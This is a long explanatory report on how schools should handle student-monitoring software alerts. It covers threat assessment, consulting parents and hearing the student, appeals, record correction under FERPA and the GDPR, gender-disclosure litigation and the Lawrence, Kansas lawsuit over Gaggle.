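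If the lead thinks a child may be at serious risk, they refer the child to the local council's social care service, which should decide within one working day how to respond. If there is reasonable cause to suspect that the child is suffering significant harm, or is likely to, social workers hold a strategy discussion with the police, health staff and others who know the child, often including the school. They decide whether to begin a formal child protection enquiry and whether the child needs immediate protection. In an emergency, any member of staff can call the police or social care directly.

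An American threat assessment team considers whether a student will hurt someone, while participants in a strategy discussion consider whether a child is being harmed or is likely to be. This difference in focus can change how adults see the same alert. A boy who writes about stabbing a classmate may be a victim of violence at home or exploitation by a gang, and social workers and health staff may know things that no school record contains. The head teacher remains responsible for decisions about punishment.

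The English arrangement has weaknesses too. It depends heavily on one person's judgement about what to refer, and a council with too few social workers may accept only the most serious cases. It also has no equivalent of the transient category, so a school must work out how to close a case about a bad joke. An English school could use Cornell's six questions for this, and an American team could routinely ask whether the student who made the threat is also in danger.

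### Staffing, nights and holidays

Cornell and colleagues estimate that a school will assess about 1.5% of its students for threats each year. At that rate, the invented district of 10,000 students would conduct about 150 assessments a year, as well as checking 339 alerts. The profession recommends one counsellor for every 250 students, but the American average in 2023–24 was one for every 376. At the average ratio, the district would have about 27 counsellors, each handling five or six assessments and 12 or 13 alerts a year.

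The workload is heavier than it looks from those numbers, because after the assessment someone has to meet the student again, keep the safety plan up to date and speak to the family. Alerts also arrive unpredictably, and one school may have several in a week. The National Center for School Safety (NC2S) lists heavy caseloads, staff turnover and too few staff among the factors that weaken these programmes. Training alone often takes the whole team away from its normal work for a day.

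Some school threat assessment teams are barely active. In 2017–18, 13% of Virginia's teams never met and another 10% met once, according to Cornell and Maeng. A small primary school may go a year without a student making a threat, but only 53% of high school staff in the state knew that their school used threat assessment, and staff who don't know about the team won't bring it an alert.

There may be nobody to consult at night or in the holidays. Under the ASCA standards, counsellors should oppose alert tools that require constant monitoring by school staff, because this does not fit the nature of school counselling. A district that buys round-the-clock alerts therefore has to pay for an on-call rota, probably shared among several schools, or contract with a crisis service, instead of adding the alerts to its counsellors' duties. English guidance requires a safeguarding lead or deputy to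 be available during school hours in term time, and leaves cover at other times to each school.

A full team is seldom necessary at midnight. One trained person can phone the student and parents, ask the basic questions, and arrange for someone to stay with the student or secure a weapon. The team can meet on the next school day to decide on support and discipline. In the summer, that day may be weeks away, so the district needs a small standing team with access to contact details and earlier records. No student should start the autumn term suspended because staff were unavailable over the summer to hear an explanation.

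### AI-assisted threat assessment in 2026

A language model can transcribe an interview, summarise a long student file and suggest whether a threat is transient or substantive. Districts have reason to want this help because they have so few counsellors. But the randomised trial tested trained people following a set of guidelines, so a vendor that builds the same steps into an AI product can't claim the trial's results for that product.

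A suggested category is the riskiest of these features. A model trained on schools' past decisions will probably reproduce their tendency to call transient threats substantive. The ASCA standards also limit counsellors to valid, reliable, research-supported assessments that they are trained to use. A feature does not meet that standard if its vendor has never compared its suggestions with what students went on to do. If a district uses such a feature anyway, the team should record its own category before seeing the software's, so that the suggestion can't anchor its judgement.

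Omissions in a model's summary can be hard to notice. A model may reduce a 20-page file to three violent incidents and leave out that the student trusts a particular teacher, or that two of the incidents happened in the month a parent died. The team should read the original records before imposing any serious restriction. A person should conduct the interview, since much of its value comes from starting a relationship with the student.

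Software is better suited to tasks that people forget. It can remind a counsellor to see a student again in two weeks, show that nobody has phoned the parents, or reopen a closed case when a new alert arrives. Such a reminder might have helped in the Colorado case, where the safety plan lacked follow-up.

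## Consulting parents and hearing the student

Calling a student's parents may reveal that a flagged message quotes a song or that the student's grandparent died last week. Child protection workers consult families when making decisions, and a treaty gives students in most countries the right to be heard.

### What the UN convention requires

Every UN member except the United States has joined the 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child. The United States signed it in 1995 but has never ratified it, so American schools have no duties under it, although a district can adopt its standards as policy.

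Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. Because they are "a" primary consideration and not the only one, a school may also weigh the safety of other students. Article 12 gives every child who can form views the right to express them in all matters affecting the child, and adults must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. The child must also have an opportunity to be heard in administrative proceedings, either directly or through a representative.

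The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the expert body that monitors the convention, explained Article 12 in its 2009 General Comment 12, *The right of the child to be heard*. The comment gives school suspensions and expulsions as examples of administrative proceedings. In a hearing as it describes one, adults prepare the child by explaining what is happening, listen in a setting where the child can talk freely, and judge how well the child understands the matter. Afterwards they tell the child how the child's views affected the result and how to complain. A student may also choose to stay silent.

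In General Comment 14 (2013), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child listed safeguards for deciding what is in a child's best interests. The right-hand column applies them to alerts.

| Safeguard | What it would mean after an alert |
|---|---|
| The child's own views | Someone explains the process to the student and asks what they think |
| Verified facts | A trained person checks the alert and talks to people who know the student before anyone relies on it |
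| Speed suited to a child | The school decides quickly and reviews any restriction at reasonable intervals |
| Qualified professionals | People trained in child development assess the student, if possible as a team |
| Legal representation | A student whose case goes to a court or similar body has a lawyer |
| Reasons | The school explains what it weighed, and why if it disagreed with the student |
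| Review | The student can challenge the decision |
| Impact assessment | The district studies the likely effects on children before it adopts the system |

The committee expects teachers to follow a formal procedure for a suspension, but not for everyday decisions such as moving a student to another desk. Speed and thoroughness can also conflict, because nobody can interview everyone who knows a student within an hour. When a school must act on incomplete facts, it helps to follow the committee's advice to prefer measures that adults can later revise.

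The committee addresses automated systems in its *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights* in the digital environment. It notes that such systems can draw inferences about a child's inner state, and asks governments to ensure that nobody uses them to limit children's opportunities or development. It also says that organisations should generally use data only for the purpose for which they gathered it, a standard that the police list in Pasco County, Florida, would have failed. The committee opposes digital surveillance of children that is routine, indiscriminate or done without their knowledge, including in schools.

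Software that reads every student's documents all year is hard to reconcile with that last standard. But general comments interpret the convention and do not bind governments as the treaty does. The requirement that a person consult the student before acting on an alert comes from Article 12, not General Comment 25, and it applies whether the first report came from software or a teacher.

### How child protection workers involve families

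Under England's statutory guidance, *Working Together to Safeguard Children*, schools, social workers, health staff and the police should be open with parents about their concerns and about what information they share, as long as this is safe for the child. Professionals should also give parents the information needed to take part in decisions, but they don't need a parent's consent to report a danger. A safeguarding lead who is worried by an alert would therefore normally phone the parents before contacting social care, or at about the same time, but would call social care first if phoning the parents might put the child at risk.

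Family group decision-making gives relatives a larger role. New Zealand wrote the method into law in 1989, and many English councils use it when a child might have to go into care. An independent coordinator invites parents, relatives and family friends to a meeting. Professionals explain their concerns, then leave the family to make a plan in private. The professionals accept the plan if it keeps the child safe.

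Evidence for the method was weak for a long time. Sharon Dijkstra and colleagues combined 14 controlled studies in a 2016 meta-analysis and found no overall reduction in child maltreatment or in placements away from home. A large English randomised trial, which the research centre Foundations published in 2023, had better results. Councils began care proceedings for 59% of children whose families they had referred for a meeting, compared with 72% of the others. A year later, 36% of the referred children were in care, compared with 45% of the others.

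The trial involved families close to losing their children, and it measured court cases and care, so it can't show whether a phone call about an alert prevents a wrongful suspension. It does suggest that relatives can find safe arrangements that professionals would have missed. A full meeting takes weeks to organise and would be excessive for most alerts, but a counsellor can still ask its central question of who else the student trusts. An aunt who lives nearby might sit with a suicidal student until the parents get home, or keep the family's medicines at her house.

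Parents may not know that their child has thought about suicide. Jason Jones and colleagues (2019) compared the answers of more than 5,000 American adolescents with those of a parent or other close adult. About half of the adults were unaware when the adolescent reported having thought about suicide, and nearly half of the adolescents denied such thoughts when the adult reported them. A mother's report that her son is fine is useful, but a school should also hear from him before closing a case about suicide.

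### Texas: before a threat assessment

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 473* made consultation with parents a legal duty in 2023. The duty is now part of the Texas Education Code's *Threat Assessment and Safe and Supportive School Program and Team*. Before a team assesses a student, it must notify a parent. During the assessment, it must give the parent an opportunity to take part, in person or remotely, and to submit information. Afterwards, it must give the parent its findings and conclusions. The duty covers threats of self-harm as well as violence.

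Staff may still act immediately against an imminent threat. The Texas School Safety Center's *Behavioral Threat Assessment and Management for Educators and Administrators* advises teams to deal with the emergency first and call the parents once the immediate danger to life has passed. The team doesn't need parental permission for the assessment, which goes ahead even if a parent objects.

The center reads "participate" narrowly. Under this reading, an interview with the parent is enough, and parents may not join the team because its members see confidential information about other people. An interview can be real consultation if the team holds it before reaching a conclusion. But a parent who only answers questions may never learn what worries the team, and so can't correct any mistakes behind that worry. The interviewer should describe the concern before asking about it.

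A parent's information can affect a student's record for years. The center gives teams three possible findings: the report was a misunderstanding or false, the team could not verify it, or the threat was credible. If the team can't verify a report, it keeps watching the student. A father who can show that a flagged message came from a film script may change that finding to a misunderstanding, which closes the case. Whatever the finding, the assessment stays in the student's record until their 24th birthday and goes with them if they change schools.

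In 2025 the legislature also passed two rules for students in special education. One requires the team to include someone who understands student disabilities and how they manifest. The other requires it to include a specialist or special education teacher with specific knowledge of the student's disability. A team that meets the second rule will normally meet the first.

The Texas duties apply to the assessment. They don't require a principal to wait for its result before suspending a student, and they don't expressly require the team to hear the student. A Texas principal could still call a mother without letting her answer affect the punishment, as the Marana principal allegedly did in Arizona.

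#### A broader Texas rule

In June 2026 the Texas Education Agency proposed a rule on telling parents about students' health and well-being. Under the rule, a school should tell parents before changing how it monitors a student's well-being, or within three school days if that is impossible. If a student disclosed a worrying change in behaviour, such as suicidal thoughts, violence or drug use, staff would have to tell the parents within one school day or as soon as feasible.

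The proposal defines monitoring as planned and recurring observation. A decision to watch one student more closely after an alert would probably count as monitoring. It is less clear whether software that scans every student counts, or whether a student "discloses" something by typing it into a draft and deleting it.

Staff could ask about a student's general well-being without parental consent, but they would need consent in advance for a mental health screening, except in an emergency. The standard screening questions about suicide might well count as such a screening. The emergency exception plainly covers a student who writes about dying tonight, but it may not cover a sad poem from last month. A Texas district should agree with its lawyer on which questions a counsellor may ask before reaching a parent.

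First Focus on Children, a Washington advocacy group, opposed parts of the proposal in its *Comments in Opposition, in Part, to Proposed New 19 TAC §103.1105* (2026). It supported parents' role in raising their children but complained that, under the rule, telling parents and getting their permission "must always prevail" over other concerns, while the student has almost no active part. "Always" goes too far, because the proposal has an exception for likely abuse. The complaint about the student is fairer, because staff would have to encourage the student to talk to a parent, or arrange that conversation, but would not have to ask what the student wanted.

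### Florida: before an involuntary examination

A 2015 Florida bill, summarised in the Florida Senate's *Involuntary Examinations of Minors*, required principals to notify parents immediately after a student was removed from school for an involuntary examination. The law now requires a reasonable attempt to reach the parents before the student leaves. The Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025) define this as "reasonable diligence and care" in contacting a parent, guardian or other known emergency contact. Staff must try the available methods, such as calls, texts and emails, and record each attempt.

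Calling before anyone decides on an examination gives the family a chance to offer something better, such as an appointment that afternoon with the student's own therapist. But the statute doesn't require staff to start calling until someone has decided to begin the examination, so a principal can comply without consulting a mother, just by telling her where officers are about to take her son.

The duty to involve a mental health professional may do more to change the decision. Sarasota County Schools' *5.55 Notification of Involuntary Examination* requires school staff or police to first try to contact, in person or by video, a professional who can start an examination, unless the child is in imminent danger or endangers others. The professional may find that the student can safely go home. In Polk County, where Gaggle alerts led to involuntary hospitalizations, a school board could ask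 how many of these followed contact with such a professional, and how many parents answered the phone before their child was taken away.

### When the danger may be at home

Calling a parent can make things worse if the parent is hurting the child. General Comment 14 recognises that keeping a family together may conflict with protecting a child from abuse. The Texas and Florida rules allow for such cases in different ways.

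| Rule | When staff may withhold or delay notice | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed Texas rule | A reasonably prudent person would believe that telling the parent is likely to lead to abuse or neglect | Staff refer the decision to the principal or superintendent, and the school documents it |
| Florida, involuntary examination | The principal thinks a delay is in the student's best interest, and someone has reported suspected abuse to the state hotline | The delay may last no more than 24 hours |
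| Florida, suspected crime against a child | Notice would impede a report to the police or child welfare | The exception depends on the report |

The last row comes from *Reminder of Florida Parental Rights and Protections in Education* (2025), a letter from the Florida Department of Education to the state's schools.

The exception to contacting parents should cover likely abuse or neglect, not an argument or having a phone taken away. Many students would rather their parents did not know, and if that were reason enough, schools would call few parents. Staff should look for specific evidence, such as the student's own words, an injury or an earlier report, but "My dad will kill me" in a message about a failed test is usually a figure of speech. A counsellor can ask what the student thinks will happen at home, since a frightened student will often answer differently from an embarrassed one.

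If the answer suggests abuse, the counsellor should report it to child protective services, or in England to the council's social care service, and ask that service when and how to tell the parents. The counsellor should not investigate, because repeated or leading questions can distort a child's account and weaken a later prosecution. The counsellor only needs to write down the child's exact words and learn what is needed to keep the child safe.

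When staff can't safely call a parent, the student still needs an adult on their side. A parent who lives elsewhere, a grandparent or a social worker may be able to fill that role. Before phoning the other parent in the same house, staff should find out whether that parent can keep the call private.

### Sexuality and gender identity

Monitoring software can reveal that a student is gay or transgender to adults the student had not told. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 29% of LGBTQ+ students said that monitoring had outed them or another student they knew. The figure doesn't measure how often outing happens, because several students may have had the same person in mind. In 2025, The Seattle Times and the Associated Press reported that alerts in Vancouver, Washington, had potentially outed at least six students to school officials.

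In 2023, Gaggle stopped flagging words such as "gay" and "lesbian", the education news site The 74 reported. Those words alone no longer trigger an alert, but an alert about self-harm can still disclose what a student has kept from their parents. If a student writes that they want to die because their parents would never accept a transgender child, the alert reveals both the suicide risk and the student's gender identity. A counsellor has strong reasons to tell the parents about the risk, but whether the counsellor may keep the student's gender identity from them is now legally contested in the United States.

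#### *Mirabelli v. Bonta*

California's policies required school staff to use the names and pronouns that students chose, and barred staff from telling parents about a student's gender identity without the student's consent. Parents and teachers sued, and a federal district court ordered schools to stop misleading parents about their children's gender identity. The Ninth Circuit suspended that order during the appeal. On 2 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court restored the order for the parents but not for the teachers in *Mirabelli v. Bonta*.

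The Court held that parents with religious objections would probably win under the First Amendment, and that objecting parents in general would probably win under the Due Process Clause because they have a right not to be "shut out of participation" in decisions about their children's mental health. One couple did not learn that their daughter was living as a boy at school until after she had attempted suicide in the eighth grade. In a concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett pointed to evidence that the state's policy applied even when parents asked directly.

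The decision is preliminary, as Barrett stressed, and governs only what happens while the appeal continues. It protects only California parents who object to the policies or seek religious exemptions. The Court also said that a state could withhold the information from parents who would engage in abuse. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissented mainly because the Court had decided a hard question on its emergency docket, without full briefing or oral argument. She accepted that California's policy "could have crossed the constitutional line".

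Seven weeks later, the Court declined to hear a similar case from Massachusetts, *Foote v. Ludlow School Committee*. This left in place a First Circuit ruling that a school had not violated parents' rights by following a student's wishes about names and disclosure, according to Religion Clause's *Certiorari Denied in Challenge to School Policy on Gender Transitioning Students* (2026). Because declining a case does not settle who was right, the law may differ between regions for some time.

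It is also changing within California. A state law, AB 1955, bars districts from forcing staff to disclose a student's gender identity or sexual orientation without consent. Education Week (2026) noted that this law was not at issue in *Mirabelli*. But in June, the Ninth Circuit's *City of Huntington Beach v. Gavin Newsom* (2026) read *Mirabelli* as giving objecting parents a right to information about symptoms of gender dysphoria (distress at a mismatch between a person's gender identity and their sex at birth). The court blocked enforcement of parts of AB 1955, but only for seven parents. In September, another judge let the Chino Valley district disclose a student's gender identity to parents who ask, but refused to lift an injunction against its policy of notifying all parents of transgender students, according to LAist's *Judge says Chino Valley Unified can disclose a student's gender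 identity* (2026).

The distinction between volunteering information and answering a request also matters in a dispute between California and the federal government. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) gives parents access to their children's school records. Walsh (2026) reports in *California Sues Ed. Dept. in Clash Over Gender Disclosures to Parents* that the US Department of Education found California was breaking the act by pressing schools to withhold information about gender transitions. The state replied that the act requires schools to disclose records only when a parent asks.

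#### What each side wants

Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group that helped represent the parents in *Foote*, argues that schools should treat parents as partners, not obstacles. Its *Foote v. Ludlow School Committee* adds that children suffer when officials lie to parents. The Thomas More Society (2026), which backed the parents in *Mirabelli*, welcomed the June order as a ruling that California can't bar districts from requiring notification. The ACLU of Southern California replied that AB 1955 still applies to everyone except the seven parents. It argues that outing can leave a young person unsafe or homeless, and that schools should judge each case separately and work with families whenever that is safe.

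The daughter's suicide attempt strongly supports telling parents about a danger to their child's life, since they could have sought treatment earlier, but it provides less support for telling every parent everything that software finds. The ACLU makes a good point about individual judgement, but staff need time to exercise it, and they have no time to do so when an email goes to a parent portal automatically.

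#### What this means for an alert

The reasoning about mental health in *Mirabelli* applies to many alerts, although the case did not concern monitoring software. A district that hid a student's suicidal thoughts from a fit parent would be in a weak legal position and would break the counselling profession's rules. Sexual orientation is different because the Court relied on the link between gender dysphoria and mental health, and a message showing only that a boy likes another boy has no such link.

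If an alert reveals both a danger and something about a student's identity, the counsellor should ask the student what their parents already know and whether they would like help telling them. The counsellor should then tell the parents about the danger and, where the law allows, leave the student to tell them the rest. If the message concerns gender and the parents have asked about it or objected to secrecy, the counsellor needs advice from the district's lawyer before withholding that information, because whether it can be withheld may depend on the state.

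No one should promise the student that the secret is safe, because a saved alert is probably a school record that a parent can ask to see. A district can reduce that risk beforehand by not flagging words about identity and by keeping only the part of a message that shows a danger.

### How to hear a student

A principal can spend two minutes giving a student the brief hearing that *Goss* requires and learn nothing. How much the principal learns depends mostly on how the conversation begins and what kind of questions the principal asks.

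The interviewer should start by explaining, in words the student understands, that the school's software flagged a sentence in a document, that a person has read it, and that the school has not yet decided anything. The student should see the whole sentence and the text around it. The interviewer should then explain what could happen next, who will hear the student's answers, and that the student may decline to answer. If the conversation could lead to punishment, the interviewer should say so at the start.

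A supporting adult helps the student follow the questions and ask for a break. A parent is usually the best choice, but the student might prefer an aunt or a teacher, and some students need an interpreter or someone who understands their disability. Neither the person who will decide the punishment nor a police officer can fill this role. Part of the conversation should take place without the parents, since few teenagers will talk about suicide or trouble at home in front of them.

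#### Open questions

Research on interviewing children consistently finds that they give longer and more accurate answers to open prompts, like "Tell me about this sentence," than to questions that suggest an answer, like "You were angry with Sam, weren't you?" Once the student has given their own account, the interviewer can ask about missing details, such as who Sam is and what happened the day before.

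Questions about safety should still be direct. "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" is a closed question, but it doesn't suggest which answer the adult wants.

#### No pressure to confess

Young people are more likely than adults to accept blame for things they did not do. In a 2003 experiment, Allison Redlich and Gail Goodman falsely told participants that they had crashed a computer by pressing a forbidden key. When asked to sign a statement taking responsibility, 59% of young adults signed, compared with 72% of 15- and 16-year-olds and 78% of 12- and 13-year-olds. The consequences of signing were milder than a suspension, so the rates in a school may be lower. Still, a student in a principal's office who is told that "the system" has caught them is in a rather similar position.

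Staff should not offer leniency in return for an admission, claim that the software has proved what the student meant, or ask for a signed confession. They should also not treat silence as an admission, because the student may be frightened or may want to speak to a parent first.

The risks grow when the police take part. In *J.D.B. v. North Carolina* (2011), officers and school administrators had questioned a 13-year-old about burglaries in a closed conference room without calling his grandmother, his guardian. An assistant principal urged him to do the right thing, and he confessed. The Supreme Court held that a child's age affects whether the police must warn the child of their rights. A school that only wants to know whether a message was a joke should keep officers out of the room unless someone there may be in danger.

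#### Recording what the answer changed

The interviewer should write down the school's provisional decision before the conversation and the final one after it. For an invented student whose alert quoted violent lyrics, the record might look like this:

- **Before:** two-day suspension for a written threat.
- **The student's account:** the lines come from a song that he was copying out for a friend.
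- **Check:** the lyrics match, and the friend confirms the story.
- **After:** no suspension; the principal tells the student and his father that the matter is closed.

If the decision stays the same, staff should record why the student's answer did not change it. "Student denied it" is not an explanation. They should also record how they checked the student's account, because a principal who hears the student but never looks up the lyrics has not considered the answer.

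### Two phone calls

Software flags a page in a 15-year-old's school account. The page is headed "Who dies first" and lists six classmates. It mentions no weapon or date, so the emergency exception doesn't apply.

In the first version, the assistant principal phones the girl's mother at 2:10 p.m. He politely describes the list, says the school has suspended her daughter for three days and asks the mother to collect her by three. The mother says the list is for a murder mystery party on Saturday, and all six people on it are coming. He thanks her and says she can put this in a letter if she wants to appeal. He has notified her promptly and listened to her, but nothing she said could have changed the outcome of the call.

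In the second version, a counsellor has already spoken to the girl, who gave the same explanation. The assistant principal phones her mother at 1:30 p.m. He reads out the whole page and says that he hasn't decided what to do and is considering anything from no action to a suspension. Then he asks what the mother knows. After she tells him about the party, he asks whether her daughter has fallen out with anyone on the list, whether she has seemed different lately and whether there are guns in the house. He also asks what the mother thinks the school should do. The mother offers to send him the invitation.

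He says he will check it and call back by 2:30. The invitation has the same six names, with a character for each. He calls the mother back to say that the school is taking no action and will tell her daughter so before the last lesson. If the mother had known nothing about a party, or had said that two of the girls on the list had been bullying her daughter, he would have had a reason to bring in the assessment team before deciding.

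## Giving reasons, hearing appeals and correcting records

A family may still think the school's decision is wrong after being consulted. To contest it, they need to know what the school based it on, and they need an answer before the restriction ends.

### What the notice should contain

The family should receive the flagged material and the text around it, because a parent who sees only a category such as "violence" cannot spot an obvious mistake. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, public records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation include flags on students who had visited pages with the text of Genesis or *Romeo and Juliet*.

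The notice should also name the software and explain its part in the case, because the parents may otherwise assume that a classmate or teacher reported their child. It should state who made the decision and why, when the restriction ends and how to appeal. The people, school and software in the following letter are invented.

> Tuesday, 3:30 p.m.
>
> Dear Mr and Mrs Okafor,
>
> I have suspended Daniel for two school days, this Thursday and Friday.
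>
> On Monday evening SchoolScan, the software that checks school accounts, flagged a comment Daniel wrote to Sam in a shared history project: "Touch my slides again and I'll break your fingers." I attach the whole comment thread. SchoolScan labelled the comment "Violence: high". I did not use that label in reaching my decision.
>
> I spoke today to Daniel, to you and to our counsellor, Ms Reyes. Daniel said Sam had deleted his work, and the document's history confirms it. I accept that he does not mean to injure Sam. I am suspending him because he shoved Sam last week, promised me he would leave him alone, and then wrote this.
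>
> Daniel's account stays open and his teachers will send him work. The suspension ends on Friday at 3:30 p.m. and I will not extend it.
>
> To appeal, phone or email Ms Hall at the district office by noon tomorrow. She has had no part in this case. She will see everything I saw, listen to Daniel and you, and decide by 5 p.m. tomorrow. She can cancel or shorten the suspension. If she has not decided by then, Daniel should come to school on Thursday as usual.
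>
> You may also see Daniel's full record and ask us to correct it.
>
> J. Moreno, Principal

The principal tells the parents which parts of Daniel's account she accepted, so they can focus on what is still in dispute, such as whether he shoved Sam. She could not have written the third paragraph if her only reason had been a score.

The notice for a shorter restriction can be shorter, but someone must still make sure the student receives it. A student can't read an email sent to a locked account, so the explanation and a phone number should appear on the login screen.

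### An appeal that ends before the restriction does

In Marana, the student had already served 11 days of his suspension when the district cut it to nine. A school can avoid this by deciding the appeal before the restriction begins, as in Daniel's case, or early enough that a successful appeal spares the student most of it. The deadlines below are judgements, like the time limits for the restrictions.

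| Restriction | Who decides the appeal | Decision due |
|---|---|---|
| Held file | A staff member who did not review the alert | Within an hour if the work is due, otherwise the same day |
| Removal from class for the rest of the day | Another administrator, by phone if necessary | Within an hour |
| Account locked for 24 hours | Another administrator | Within four hours |
| Suspension of 10 days or less | A district official | Before it starts, or by the end of the first day if the student is already out |
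| Longer suspension | A hearing officer from outside the school | Before it starts, or within five school days after an emergency removal |

If the school misses the deadline, the restriction should end, unless it is one of the few that must stay in place until someone reviews it, such as the quarantine of a possible sexual image of a child.

The person who hears the appeal should not have taken part in the first decision, supervised the alert or advised the principal. In a small district everyone may have been involved, but two neighbouring districts can agree to hear each other's appeals.

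That person needs the same evidence as the principal, including the vendor reviewer's notes and anything staff wrote down. The family should see it too, with other students' names covered where necessary. The official should consider the facts afresh. If the official asks only whether the principal acted reasonably, the appeal will fail whenever a careful principal believed a false report.

Appeals probably take less staff time than administrators fear. In the invented district, 66 alerts a year remain after the counsellor's check. If all of them led to restrictions, a third of the families appealed and each appeal took two hours, the district would spend 44 hours a year on appeals.

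An appeal cannot come quickly enough to stop a police visit or an ambulance, but the family can still ask the district to review the referral, correct the record and repair what harm it can.

### Seeing and correcting records under FERPA

American parents have a separate route through FERPA, the federal law on school records. The U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA* regulations define an education record as one that directly relates to a student and is maintained by the school or a party acting for it. An alert about a named student should normally qualify even if the only copy is on the vendor's server. The rights belong to the parents until the student turns 18, though a school may give younger students rights of their own.

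*Does My Child Have a Permanent School Record?* explains that the school must let parents inspect the record within 45 days of a request. That is too long for an appeal against a two-day suspension, so the school's own procedure has to provide the evidence sooner.

Parents who think a record is inaccurate, misleading or an invasion of the student's privacy can ask the school to amend it. If the school refuses, they can demand a hearing. eCFR's *What Are the Procedures for Amending Education Records?* sets out the minimum rules:

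- The person in charge may work for the school but must have no direct interest in the outcome.
- The family may present evidence and bring a lawyer at their own expense.
- The decision must be in writing, rest only on the evidence at the hearing and include reasons.

A family that loses may add a statement to the record. The school must keep the statement as long as it keeps the disputed part, and include the statement whenever it discloses that part.

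The FERPA hearing is more formal than anything *Goss* requires for a short suspension, but it can't overturn the suspension. USD 443, a Kansas school district, tells parents in its notice that FERPA covers factual errors and not substantive decisions such as grades, evaluations or discipline. Parents could therefore use FERPA to correct a record that attributed another student's message to their son, but not to argue that his own message deserved a milder punishment.

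A risk score is harder to classify. The school may reply that the record is accurate because the software did produce a score of 87, or that a score is an evaluation. The parents could answer that the score is misleading because most students with such scores do nothing wrong. FERPA gives them no right to learn how the software calculated the score. Student Privacy Compass' *9 Steps to Privacy* says that parents have a right to a process, not to a particular result, but that a school may remove a behaviour record voluntarily.

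Records that a school's law enforcement unit creates and keeps for law enforcement purposes can fall outside FERPA, even if the unit is an office of unarmed security guards. A district like Polk County, where alerts went to a safety programme with officers, might argue that parents have no federal right to see the alerts. But education records that staff pass to such a unit keep their protection, so a district can preserve parents' rights by sending alerts to a counsellor or administrator first.

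The Student Press Law Center's *FERPA* guide argues that ordinary security footage is usually not an education record, and that parents can't demand a hearing about its accuracy. But the National Association of College and University Attorneys notes that federal officials generally treat a record as directly related to a student if it contains information that identifies the student. A clip that a school saves because software mistook a named student's phone for a gun is much more likely to count as an education record than a day's footage of a corridor.

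The Supreme Court held in Gonzaga University v. Doe (2002) that families can't sue a school for breaking FERPA. They can instead complain to the Department of Education.

### Access and explanation in Europe

Under the GDPR, the rights of access and correction belong to the student. A parent usually exercises them for a young child, but a teenager who understands the request can make it alone. This matters if an alert reveals something the student has not told their parents.

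The school must normally answer a request within a month, but it can take up to two more months if the request is complex. It must provide a copy of the student's personal data and name the recipients, or at least the kinds of recipient. It must also correct inaccurate data and tell each recipient about the correction, unless telling them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the student disputes the accuracy of an alert, they can ask the school to stop using it while someone checks.

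For fully automated decisions, the student can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because a credit company's automated assessment rated her finances as inadequate. When she asked why, the credit company cited trade secrecy.

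The Court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company thought an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. National law could not exclude all trade secrets from disclosure in advance.

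For the invented 16-year-old with a misconduct score of 87, a useful explanation might be that the score would have been 57 without his six absences in March. His mother could then point out that he was in hospital that month, whereas she could do nothing with a list of the model's 40 inputs.

This right applies only to automated decisions covered by Article 22, so a school whose staff genuinely review each case may not owe the student an explanation of the score. The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that staff make with high-risk systems, but its high-risk list for education does not include message monitoring. A school should therefore promise the explanation in its own policy.

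### When the vendor holds the evidence

A right to see a record is of little use if the school never obtained it. The alert email may contain one sentence, while the vendor keeps the surrounding conversation, the reviewer's notes and the version of the model that produced the alert. If the district changes vendors, it may lose access to all of this material.

Some districts also keep their own settings secret. The Knight First Amendment Institute asked the Grapevine-Colleyville district in Texas which keywords and websites it monitored or blocked. The district refused to say, citing the state's exemption for network security. The institute is suing for the records and argues that the district never explained how disclosure would cause a security breach.

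Publishing a complete keyword list could help students avoid detection. But a district reveals very little of that list by telling one family which words triggered their child's alert, and the student already knows what they typed.

The district can settle most of this in the contract. The vendor should supply the full alert within one school day of a request, identify the threshold and model version it used, and keep that material until any appeal ends. The district should refuse any clause that lets the vendor withhold from a student the evidence used against them. When the contract ends, the vendor should return the records and confirm in writing what it has deleted.

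### The Lawrence lawsuit

In Lawrence, Kansas, students spent months trying to find out who was monitoring them and on what terms. The school district had signed a $162,000 contract with Gaggle in 2023 and started using its software that November. Student journalists objected that the software exposed their confidential reporting, and administrators agreed to exempt them. The students allege that the district never honoured the exemption, according to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026).

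Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence school district on 1 August 2025. They argue that the district violates the Fourth Amendment by searching every student's files without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing, and the First by removing their work. They want damages and a permanent injunction. According to the complaint, quoted in Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court for use of AI-powered surveillance* (2025), art students discovered that files were missing only by comparing their school accounts with personal backups. Administrators made one student describe every image in her portfolio. The students recovered the work after "months of advocacy".

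Two weeks later, the students asked for an emergency order to stop the district from banning coverage of the lawsuit in the Lawrence High School newspaper. In a *Memorandum and Order* (2025), Judge Kathryn Vratil of the federal district court in Kansas refused, noting that the district had already withdrawn the ban.

#### A new vendor

In October 2025 the superintendent, Jeanice Swift, told the court that the Gaggle contract had ended that summer. The district argued that the students therefore had no reason to seek an order against future monitoring, according to the Lawrence Journal-World article *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*. The district did not mention in its filings that it had replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, a similar product. The school board had not voted on the change, which Swift later said would save about $38,700 a year.

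The district eventually admitted that it had not told the public about the switch, but it denied breaking the law. According to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents*, it argued that students have no reasonable expectation of privacy on school-owned platforms, and that federal law permits the monitoring and may require it. It also said that the software only flagged and "temporarily quarantined" material, and that students who disliked it could use Microsoft 365, which neither product monitored.

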